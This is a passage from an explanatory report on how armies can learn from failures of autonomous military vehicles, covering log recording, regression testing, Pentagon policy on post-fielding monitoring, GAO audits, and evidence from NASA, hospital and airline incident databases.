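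If the enemy destroys a vehicle, its log is lost too, so the surviving logs can understate how often the software fails. Suppose 100 vehicles enter jammed areas and 80 return, and the software makes a serious error in 4 of the vehicles that return and 10 of the 20 that are lost. The error rate in the surviving logs would be 5 per cent, but the true rate would be 14 per cent. Vehicles can reduce this problem by sending each other short summaries of their logs over links that still work, so that those that return carry part of the lost vehicles' logs.

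The log can also be lost if a vehicle erases its memory to keep its software from the enemy. Engineers can avoid this by protecting the log with public-key encryption, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. The vehicle carries only the locking key, so an enemy who captures the vehicle can't read the log, but the army can if it recovers the wreck.

Logs can also help or harm the operator in a legal investigation. The promise of confidentiality covers what witnesses tell a safety board, but a recording is factual evidence that legal investigators can normally use too. An operator whose every click is recorded may be less willing to try an unusual solution. But the log can also show that the operator's screen gave no sign of a tractor.

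With good logs, an army can look for problems without waiting for someone to report them. Air forces already scan routine flight recordings for events such as unusually steep descents. A Department of Defense instruction on aviation hazards requires the services to plan for this kind of analysis when they specify any crewed aircraft or any drone in Group 3 or above. The requirement doesn't cover Groups 1 and 2, which are drones of up to about 25 kilograms and include many of the cheap ones that armies now buy in large numbers. The services may also leave out the analysis where it would not be cost-effective. That is reasonable for a single cheap drone, but thousands of drones may share the same software fault.

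### One fix for a hundred vehicles

Soldiers have to learn each lesson individually, and they forget it or move to other jobs. Engineers can install corrected software on a hundred vehicles in a night, as long as those vehicles have a good data link.

Engineers can also turn the recorded scene into a regression test, a stored case that they run again after every change to the software. Each new version receives the images from the junction and fails if it reports infantry. The test takes little effort to run. It should include variations, such as other tractors, dusk, rain and different numbers of people, and the engineers should keep some of these out of the training data, because software can learn to recognise one set of images without getting better at similar scenes.

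When engineers replay a log through new software, the images still show what the camera saw on the route the old software chose. If the new version would have stopped 50 metres earlier, the log does not show what the camera would have seen after stopping. Engineers can therefore use the log to test how the software labels a scene, but they need a simulator or a field trial to test what the vehicle does next.

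Retraining can also break things that used to work, because it changes numbers throughout the network. Suppose a library holds 1,000 recorded scenes, of which the old version labels 950 correctly and the retrained one 960. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 others. If five of the new errors label farm workers as infantry, the vehicle is more dangerous even though it labels more scenes correctly. The engineers should compare the versions scene by scene and reject any that makes a serious new error, whatever its average. They must also retest the runtime monitor with the new version.

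Even this doesn't catch new errors in scenes that nobody has recorded. Installing the update on a few vehicles first limits the damage from such errors, but they take longer to appear. Suppose a new fault appears on average once in 1,000 hours and each vehicle drives ten hours a day. Five vehicles would need 60 days to drive the 3,000 hours that give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. A hundred vehicles would need only three days, but all hundred would have the fault.

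During those 60 days, the other 95 vehicles keep the old fault, so how quickly to update them depends on which error is worse. If the old software might cause an attack on civilians, the army could restrict all 95 immediately, for example by keeping them away from villages, and install the new version slowly. If the enemy has learned to exploit the old fault, waiting two months may be too dangerous. Operators also need to see which version each vehicle is running, because a habit that is safe with one version may be unsafe with the other.

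### What the Pentagon requires after fielding

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, contains several of these safeguards. After a weapon's first operational tests, its users must keep collecting data as the Pentagon's chief tester directs. After any change to the system, testers must test it again, using automated tools where feasible, to show that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, they must examine how the weapon behaves in that state. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, they may have to test the whole system again.

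The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms using new data. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must check that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough, and that someone is monitoring changes in the surroundings, the data and how people use the weapon. If a later fix changes the algorithms so much that the old approval no longer covers them, the weapon needs both senior approvals again. This stops developers from fielding what is effectively a new weapon as an update, but it could also delay an important repair.

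These rules would not cover an unarmed version of the reconnaissance vehicle, even if it ran the same image software. The directive also does not create a shared incident database, set a deadline for reporting a failure or require one programme to warn another that uses similar software. A service could therefore follow every rule without sharing the pictures it collected at the junction.

The chief tester's office, which sets the standards for data collection after fielding, has fewer people than when the directive came out. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by more than half in 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later rose to 45 positions, still well below the earlier level. It is unclear whether data collection has suffered, since the services do most of that work.

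Soldiers can also pass lessons to testers. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO, after reviewing weapons testing, recommended that the services build continuous user input into their test plans. The navy disagreed because its policy already calls for programmes to work with fleet operators when defining missions and measures. But operators can't describe problems they haven't met yet, so consulting them before a test does not cover surprises in service.

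GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides the most recent official evidence on monitoring. It examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, based on six principles in a 2021 memorandum. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all were weapons.

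EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not. Four also said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles.

Three out of ten is a worrying number, but GAO warned that its sample does not represent the Pentagon's other projects. The Pentagon had counted 378 projects in total by February 2026. Some of the ten were at an early stage, according to GAO's Alissa Czyz in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, so an official might reasonably not know yet. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025. Still, engineers have to decide early what a machine will record,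 because adding sensors and storage later is expensive. The seven positive answers describe plans and do not show that anyone is using the data.

Czyz also pointed out that the six principles come from a memorandum, which carries less force than a department instruction. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that promotes them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. A council meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had in that period.

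A branch of the Pentagon's AI office plans to gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools and practices across the department, according to GAO. This could help developers choose better tests, but lessons about tools are different from records of what a vehicle did at a junction. GAO's April report found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to record lessons from buying AI. The department agreed to change that. In October it also agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried.

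Engineers can reprogram a vehicle in days only if they know what went wrong, which requires someone to have saved the images from the incident. For a system already in the field, speed and monitoring therefore support each other more than Hegseth implies when he argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk to the United States than imperfect AI.

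## Do incident databases reduce later failures?

An army might record that a vehicle mislabelled a tractor, then correct the software, expecting fewer failures. Most of the evidence on whether such records work comes from NASA, hospitals and civil transport, which have collected reports for decades and let outsiders study them. Researchers have to check separately whether people use a database, whether they change their practices and whether failures become less common, because one step does not guarantee the next.

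### Why a count of reports misleads

Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 labelling errors in a year and operators report 7 per cent of them, or 70. The army then encourages reporting and fixes some faults. The next year the fleet makes 800 errors and operators report 14 per cent, or 112. The safety office sees reports rise by 60 per cent, although errors fell by 20 per cent. If a commander instead frightened operators into silence, reports could fall while errors rose.

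Hospital incident reports miss most cases of harm. *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2023) combined 14 studies in which reviewers screened 22,589 patient records for warning signs and read the suspicious ones closely. The reviewers found 7,166 cases of harm. The hospitals' incident reports had captured an average of 7 per cent of the cases in each study, ranging from none to 37 per cent. The reviewers also missed 23 of 36 reported events in the three studies that checked for this, so the true number of harmful events was higher than either method showed.

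The share of incidents that staff report also depends on who asks them. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015), in *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, warn that the number of reports reflects staff's willingness to report, not the hospital's safety. They describe an Australian intensive care unit where senior doctors discussed incidents on ward rounds and encouraged staff to report them. Reports there revealed more preventable incidents than record review did, at much lower cost.

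An army with good vehicle logs could estimate the share of errors its operators report. If auditors check a random sample of logs and find 50 errors, of which operators reported 5, the reporting rate is about 10 per cent, so 40 reports from the whole fleet would indicate about 400 errors. The auditors would have to look at the pictures themselves, because they are checking whether the software labelled them correctly.

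Even an accurate count of failures doesn't show why they fell. New sensors, better training and less fighting can all reduce failures in the year a database opens. Armies also tend to start safety programmes after a bad year. A fleet that averages four serious accidents a year will have eight or more about once in 20 years by chance alone. The following year will probably be closer to four whatever the army does, so a new programme will seem to have worked even if it had no effect.

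Serious accidents are also too rare for an analyst to detect a modest improvement. If a database cut the average from four accidents a year to two, an analyst would need about 12 years of data from before its introduction and 12 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the database prevented only a fifth of accidents, the analyst would need nearly 90 years of data for each period.

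Near misses are far more common than accidents, by a factor of up to 300 according to work that Stavropoulou and colleagues cite, so researchers could count them to find out much sooner whether a database reduces failures. But near misses are a good substitute for accidents only if they have the same causes, and the count again depends on people's willingness to report.

### Do people use the database?

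NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a $75 million spacecraft, in September 1999 because its navigation software mixed English and metric units. That loss and others raised the concern that NASA's projects were not learning from earlier ones, and Congress asked for an audit. GAO's *NASA* (2002) surveyed all of the agency's programme and project managers about its lessons-learned database. NASA required these managers to consult the database before major milestones and to add significant lessons to it.

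The survey found that 27 per cent of respondents did not know the database existed. In the previous two years, 43 per cent had submitted nothing and 23 per cent had submitted at least one lesson. Fifty-eight per cent said that NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time. The database held over 900 lessons, which one official said took about two weeks to go through, and nobody checked whether old ones still applied.

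The managers did learn from past experience, but mostly through people nearby. About 90 per cent called themselves very knowledgeable about lessons from their own programme. None said the same about lessons from other NASA centres, and about half said they knew little about those. Colleagues already share lessons within a project, so a shared database is most useful for passing them between projects, where NASA's did worst.

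Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database and 12 had contributed to it. Six of the 16 users called it useful, and the other ten said it had not helped. One manager remarked that the project could at least say "we had checked this box". Requiring people to consult a database can therefore increase the number of users without making the database more useful.

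NASA's centres and headquarters contributed unevenly, adding 265 lessons in six years. Of these, 71 came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the only centre to contribute steadily. Another 80 came from the Kennedy Space Center in 2010 alone, and 78 of those concerned the Space Shuttle. The rules had also become weaker, and from 2007 they required managers to archive lessons only at the end of a project, when whoever had made the early decisions might have left.

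Funding did not explain the difference in contributions. Between 2008 and 2010 the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 for this work and contributed five lessons, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35. Some of Glenn's money paid for knowledge sharing across the whole agency, so these figures don't show what each lesson cost. The inspector general questioned whether the database was worth about $750,000 a year. NASA's chief engineer agreed that the agency needed a better plan, but still considered the database worth the money.

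Both audits are old, and search tools have improved since. Better search would help with the complaint that relevant lessons were hard to find, but not with two other complaints in the GAO survey, that managers had no time and that admitting a mistake could hurt their careers.

An army can avoid some of these problems by turning incidents into software tests. A regression test based on the scene at the junction can check for the same failure even if no manager or engineer on the team has heard of the incident. NASA could have done something similar by writing lessons into its engineering standards, but its Office of Inspector General found that six of its ten centres did not link lessons to standards.

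### Do practices change?

NASA counted how often people opened and searched its database, but not how often anyone applied a lesson. Research on hospitals is more informative. Stavropoulou and colleagues found 43 studies from 1999 to 2014, of which 35 examined what happened after staff reported incidents. The table lists some of the changes.

| Where | What staff changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
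| Swiss intensive care unit for newborns | A standard prescription form, double checks on some drugs, new syringe labels | Nobody evaluated it |
| Medicine dispensing | Two people check each item | Errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year |
| Australian hospital | New guidelines for two kinds of sedation and anaesthesia | Significantly fewer harmful events |
| Chicago radiotherapy department | Checklists and a pause before treatment | Significantly fewer errors of site, patient and dose |
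| Secure hospital in Wales | More flexible staffing and therapy groups, after reports revealed when violence peaked | Significantly fewer reported incidents over two years |
| Surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital | Fixes for hazards that staff had reported, with awards for the reporters | 25 of 29 improvements lasted |

These examples show that reports can lead to useful changes, but not how often they do, because a hospital whose reports led nowhere has little reason to publish a study. Stavropoulou and colleagues chose studies for their relevance and did not screen them for quality. In many of the studies, a single department described its own improvements. At Johns Hopkins, several other safety projects ran at the same time, and the researchers could not tell which of them had affected the unit's attitude to safety.

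Stavropoulou and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the organisational theorists Argyris and Schön. In single-loop learning, people correct an error but keep their goals and policies. In double-loop learning, they change the goals or policies that allowed the error. For the reconnaissance vehicle, adding tractors with towed carriers to the training images would be single-loop learning. Requiring it to include a picture in every report of infantry near villages would be closer to double-loop learning, because it changes how far the army trusts the software.

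The review found some evidence of single-loop learning but very little of double-loop learning. It also found little evidence that patients came to less harm, but few of the studies measured harm well, so this is more a gap in the evidence than a sign that reporting fails.

Later work suggests that hospitals collect far more reports than they act on. In England, staff reported 612,414 incidents in the six months to March 2012, more than 3,300 a day, and no team could investigate them all. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a 2018 commentary, argues that hospitals collect too much data and do too little with it, and that staff who see no result probably stop reporting. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites an earlier study in which only 3 per cent of reported incidents led to written recommendations on avoiding a repeat.

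Poor reports are only part of the reason. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which between 32 and 65 per cent of hospital reports contained usable information about causes. These studies covered different hospitals from those behind the 3 per cent figure, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many usable reports lead to no recommendation.

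Seferian and colleagues designed a remedy that addresses one type of medication error at a time. Nurses and their managers choose a type that worries them. The nurses learn to describe the conditions that led to an error, and for three months they report every case of that type, including near misses. Investigators then interview staff, agree on a plan with the unit's managers and tell the nurses what they found. In small trials at a Los Angeles hospital, the method was workable and the nurses liked it.

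Those trials were too small to show whether patients became safer, so the team began a larger trial that randomly chose which of 20 nursing units would use the method. With random assignment, other improvements made at the same time, such as a new drug cabinet or a hospital-wide training course, should affect both groups about equally. The trial was still under way when Seferian and colleagues published in June 2025.

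An army could copy the method with little effort. For example, operators in one brigade could spend three months reporting every scene in which one vehicle was towing another, whether or not the software labelled it correctly. Engineers would then have enough examples, rather than a single case from one junction, to identify which combinations cause errors.

### Do failures fall?

The best evidence on accidents comes from organisations that had many of them under similar conditions. Haunschild and Sullivan, in *Learning From Complexity* (2002), studied 310 American commercial airlines that had 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents from 1983 to 1997. The 12 largest airlines had 531 of these, but only 1.18 per 100,000 departures, compared with 8.78 for the smallest. The study therefore compared rates per departure rather than counts.

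Haunschild and Sullivan studied whether airlines learn more when their past accidents have varied causes. They sorted the causes in the official investigation reports into 23 categories and calculated an index for each accident, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of its causes in category i. An accident with one mechanical, one pilot and one maintenance error scores 1.10. An accident with two mechanical errors and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a single cause scores zero. For each airline, they combined the scores from the last three years, weighting the most recent year most heavily.

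Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan attribute this to varied causes making people look more deeply for explanations, whereas a run of similar accidents encourages simple ones such as blaming the pilot. The benefit went mainly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets learned more from the experience of others and from general improvements in technology.

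If armies are like airlines, a force with one type of vehicle could learn a good deal from its own incidents, while a force with dozens of types would depend more on other organisations' incidents. That would favour sharing records between services and suppliers. But the study covered airlines, which do not face an enemy, and it controlled only for measurable differences, such as size and the number of past accidents.

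*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and those of other airlines, but they improved after near misses only when there were clear warning signs of danger. The incident at the junction lacked such signs, because the mission looks like a success unless somebody opens the pictures.

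Organisations seem to learn more from failures than from successes. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) found this among organisations that launch rockets into orbit, which also forgot the lessons of failed launches more slowly. *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) found that American freight railways learned mainly from their own experience when their accident record was close to what they aimed for, and more from other railways when it was much better or worse.

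All four studies measure the effect of experience, not of a database. After a crash, an airline faces investigators, lawsuits, press coverage, frightened passengers and new regulations, any of which could make it safer even without a searchable record. Learning from other companies' accidents is the closest thing to a database effect, because the information has to pass between companies. But a regulator can produce the same effect by ordering every airline to replace a faulty part, even if the airlines never read about the accident. To isolate the effect of the database, researchers would have to compare organisations with similar accidents and similar regulators, only some of which had a shared record.

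The studies support the more modest conclusion that organisations can become safer by learning from failures, including other people's, so the aim of an incident database is realistic. Whether a particular database achieves it depends on what people do with the reports.

### Can records of the past help with something new?

Some NASA managers told the inspector general that the database was no use to them because their projects were unique. Incident databases have the same limitation when a situation is unanticipated. Even so, a record of past incidents gives some indication of how many kinds of incident it is still missing.

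Suppose an army has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them by type, and 30 of the types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet recorded is then roughly 30 divided by 200, or 15 per cent. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Of the 200 incidents in the record, 170 share their type with at least one other incident, and 30 are the only example of their type. Any of those 30 would have been a surprise if it had come last. If incidents arrive in no particular order, about 30 in 200 is therefore a fair estimate of how often the latest incident is of a new type.

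If each incident has a 15 per cent chance of being a new type, the chance of at least one new type among the next ten incidents is about 80 per cent. The 15 per cent estimate is imprecise. If another 20 types have occurred exactly twice, a standard formula for the error gives a range from about 7 to 23 per cent.

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the army divides incidents into types. If "tractor towing a burnt-out carrier, followed by 12 people" is a type, nearly every incident will be the only one of its kind and the estimate will be close to 100 per cent. With types as broad as the 23 causes in the airline study, a new one will almost never appear, although no two accidents are alike. Grouping incidents by the fix they need is most useful, because the estimate then measures how often the army will need a fix it doesn't yet have.

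The estimate may be too low, because vehicles that meet something entirely new may be less likely to return, leaving their incidents out of the record. It could also be too high, because people may be more likely to report an incident if it is strange. Hibbert and colleagues consider detecting rare, serious and new types of incident a strength of hospital reporting, but their evidence is mixed. One of their 14 studies found ten life-threatening or fatal drug reactions in patients' records, none of which appeared in the incident reports.

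### What an adapting enemy does to the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, but an enemy can change that mix. Suppose the enemy caused half of the 200 incidents, and weather, terrain and faults caused the rest. The last column of the table assumes that the enemy never repeats a trick already in the record.

| Cause | Incidents | Types seen once | Good-Turing estimate | If the enemy never repeats |
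|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, terrain, faults | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Enemy action | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| All | 200 | 30 | 15% | 55% |

The true figure is probably between 15 and 55 per cent, because an enemy will keep using an old trick on vehicles that still run the old software.

An incident database can reduce failures even if a high share of the remaining incidents are new. Suppose the fleet has 100 incidents a year in these proportions, with 85 of known types and 15 of new types. If fixes prevent 80 per cent of the known ones, 17 known and 15 new incidents remain. The total has fallen by 68 per cent, although almost half of the remaining incidents are of new types.

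An adapting enemy would undo part of this gain. The fixes block 32 attacks a year that used known tricks. If the enemy replaces every one of them with a new trick that works, the total rises from 32 to 64 incidents, and nearly three quarters of them are new. That is still 36 per cent fewer than before. Inventing and testing each new trick takes time and uses up equipment, so the actual total is likely to be between 32 and 64.

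The calculation assumes that the enemy can't read the database. Anyone who steals it gets a list of tricks that work on every vehicle the engineers have not yet updated. Sharing it widely helps other programmes learn but makes theft easier. The risk of theft is one reason to install a fix quickly after recording an incident.

### Lists of cases and lessons about weaknesses

A list of past cases is of little use against a new tactic, but a lesson about the weakness that several of those cases share may still apply. The Predator crash in March 2016 and the Reaper crash in Japan in August 2023, both described earlier, illustrate this.

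In both cases, a working command link let the position of a throttle lever override a stored plan that was keeping the aircraft safe. This similarity is hard to see in a list of cases, because the Predator crash began with a frozen workstation during a long flight and the Reaper case began with a lost link just after landing. An engineer who had described the Predator crash as a lever overriding a safe plan when the link was working might have asked what a Reaper's lever would do if a link returned seconds after touchdown.

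That lesson is much easier to draw after both accidents than after the first alone. The Predator crash also supported lessons about encryption keys, checklists and instructors who join a flight unannounced. An army can't act on every lesson an accident might support, and nothing in 2016 indicated which one would matter in Japan.

General lessons can also be too vague to use. According to GAO, NASA's training academy taught lessons that applied to every programme, such as better communication, and most managers did not regard the academy as a main source of lessons. "Image software can be wrong" is true of the vehicle at the junction, but an engineer cannot act on it. "The software gives a high confidence score to a combination of objects that is new to it" is better, because testers can build new combinations and measure how often the software gives them high scores. They may then find the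 same weakness in a scene that no incident report has described, such as one with a crane and a fuel truck.

A fix at this level is also harder for the enemy to get around. If engineers add only the tractor to the training images, the enemy can switch to a combine harvester. But if the vehicle lists the objects it has detected and sends a picture whenever the combination is new, the enemy has to find a different kind of trick.

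There is little evidence that organisations learn in this way. The airline study supports the idea indirectly, since varied causes seem to make people look for deeper ones. But finding a general weakness often means questioning a design rule or a policy, which is close to the double-loop learning that Stavropoulou and colleagues rarely found in hospitals. An army that wants such lessons will probably have to give a team the time to compare incidents across vehicles and the authority to change design rules, because neither audit of NASA gives reason to expect busy project managers to do this on their own.
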